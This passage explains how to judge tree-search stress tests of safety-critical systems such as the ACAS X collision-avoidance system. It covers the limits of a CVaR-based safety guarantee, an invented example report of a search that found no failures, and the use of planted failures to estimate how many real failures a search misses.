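*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the risk that further testing would reveal a larger difference in a program's behaviour than any seen so far. A stress tester could similarly estimate the risk of a collision by extrapolating from the shortest miss distances in random runs. This assumes that collisions follow the same pattern as near misses, which may not be true of collisions caused by sudden dives.

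### What the tail-risk guarantee covers

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) offers a safety guarantee that a tester might hope to use after a search that finds no failures. The paper modifies UCT for a planner that chooses its own actions, such as a car deciding when to change lanes. The planner tries to earn a high reward while limiting its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst share 1 − α of outcomes (the worst tenth when α = 0.9).

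Their first theorem concerns the gap between measured and true CVaR. If the measured value is within the allowed limit, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true value exceeds the limit by no more than ε, provided that the search has visited each node at least

N = 4 ln(2K/δ) / ((1 − α)² ε²) times,

where K is the number of kinds of cost. For one kind of cost, α = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, N is about 148,000. Seeds at the root of an ACAS X search get about six visits each.

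The theorem therefore limits the average bad outcome of the planner's own choices, not the probability that a system under test fails. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. A plan that crashes once in 1,000 runs has a CVaR of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 at α = 0.9, which is too small to distinguish from zero with ε = 0.1. In one of the paper's experiments, entering a hazard has a cost of 1 and the limit on CVaR is 5, so a plan that enters five hazards on every run would count as safe.

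The proof also treats runs through a node as independent, which leaves a gap similar to the one in the original UCT convergence proof.

### Reporting an unsuccessful search

A statement that tree search found no failures means little without details of the search. The following invented report uses the ACAS X settings for one starting position.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Budget | One search of 2,000 runs, each up to 50 seconds long |
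| Bonus and widening | c = 100, k = 0.5, α = 0.85; returns between −5,200 and −690 |
| Distance signal | Closest approach in feet; shortest distance found, 640 |
| Coverage | 320 first-second seeds; deepest node at 11 seconds; 37 different sequences of instructions |
| Random runs | 320 in the search and 3,000 separate ones, all harmless; failure probability at most 0.09% with 95% confidence |
| Planted failures | Found in 8 of 10 searches if gradual, 1 of 10 if sudden |

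The report includes the range of returns because the exploration constant c can't be interpreted without it. The depth of the tree shows how much of each encounter the search left to random rollouts. A large budget doesn't make up for missing details, because misleading distances can keep UCT from finding a failure within any practical number of runs.

Planted failures give the most direct evidence on the question Lee and colleagues left open. The tester weakens the system on purpose, as the Airbus and ONERA engineers did with their altered control laws, and checks how often the same search finds the defect. Suppose that 50 of 100 starting positions allow a failure and the search finds 80% of those failures. It then finds nothing at 60 positions, but 10 of these (17%) do allow a failure. If the search finds only 20%, it finds nothing at 90 positions, and 40 of these (44%) allow a failure.

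These figures apply only if the real failures are about as hard to find as the planted ones. A tester should therefore plant several kinds of failure, including some that the miss distance does not predict, and report the success rate for each kind.
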